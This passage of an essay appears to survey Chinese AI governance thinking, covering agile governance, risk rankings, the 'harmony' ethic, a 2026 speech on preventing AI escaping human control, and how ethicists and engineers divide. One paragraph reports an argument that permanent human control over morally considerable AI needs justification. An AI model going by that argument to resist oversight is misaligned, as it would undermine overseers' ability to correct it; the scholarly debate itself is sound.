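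Matching tools to risks could work for frontier risk if one type of risk were "irreversible" and came with strong tools, such as a required test or a ban. But agile governance, as Xue defines it in Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance*, favors light tools.

CAICT's ranking follows a similar logic, since it delays strong action on loss of control until the technology matures. CAICT may not have taken this from the expert committee. Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which would lead to much the same priorities. Not all Chinese experts favor waiting, however, and Zhou Hui explicitly rejects developing first and regulating later.

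Harmony has had a more complicated influence. In an interview that Zhu quotes, Zeng called human-centered AI principles short-sighted, because future systems might become conscious or count as moral agents, and people would then have to change too. Zeng tried to get "harmonious symbiosis" into UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, with support from several Asian and African experts and governments. Others objected to the word "harmony", and the final text refers to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

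This way of thinking is hard to reconcile with the rule that humans must always control AI. If an AI system deserves moral consideration, permanent control over it needs a justification, which the frontier-risk literature mostly doesn't provide. Harmony may also make people less worried about AI. Song Bing argues that Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism don't put humans at the center, which makes Chinese people less afraid of AI as a moral agent. Zhu is more cautious because studies of Chinese online opinion have produced conflicting findings about how worried people are.

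Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology, combined all three ideas, agility, sharing and harmony, in a speech in March 2026. According to the China Development Forum's record, Li said people must resolutely prevent AI from developing the ability to escape human control, and that this would take international cooperation and agile governance. Li also wanted to move from "AGI anxiety" toward the joint evolution of humans and machines, and from AI that benefits one country or company toward AI as a global public good. The ethics work shaped how Li talked about loss of control. The record of the speech doesn't mention thresholds or tests, the parts of the later agenda that came mostly from abroad.

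### Separate camps?

Around 2020, Chinese research on AI's harms and risks was divided mainly by discipline. Wu and colleagues complained that computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and sociologists were working separately, and noted that few Chinese AI researchers knew the main international conference on fairness. Worries about AGI were common among the philosophers, so long-term risk was not the concern of a separate group of engineers. In English-language debates, by contrast, people who study present harms and people who study catastrophic risk often see each other as rivals for attention and money.

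Zhu found two groups within the ethics literature, one concerned with regulating current systems and the other with AGI. But the sharpest disagreement was within the AGI group, between scholars who wanted humans to stay at the center of ethics and those who didn't. They disagreed more about values than about whether catastrophic risk deserves attention.

Senior figures have since worked on both subjects. Gong Ke, the third author of the 2020 survey, wrote the preface to *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI* (2024), from WFEO-CEIT, a committee of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. One chapter, by Wang Xiaohong, treats aligning large models with human values and embedding ethics in them as a single subject. Concordia AI lists Zeng, Gao Wen, Zhou Bowen and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan among those at its July 2024 forum on frontier safety.

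The new institutions also combine subjects, though "ethics" no longer appears in their names. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that city government bureaus set up both Zeng's Beijing institute and the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. The change in names may partly reflect where officials were willing to spend money after the Party's call for AI *anquan* supervision, although the Shanghai laboratory opened ten days before the end of the meeting that issued the call.

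The people who do the daily work are more separate. Building a hacking test requires skills that few ethicists have, and a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory can test models for deception without reading the 2019 principles. Judging by Jiang's results, the groups may be moving closer. Chinese scientists have begun to write more openly about severe harms, and Chinese social scientists have begun to write more about technical solutions. But they can write about the same topics without working together, so a better test would be to count the papers on frontier risk that have authors from both groups.
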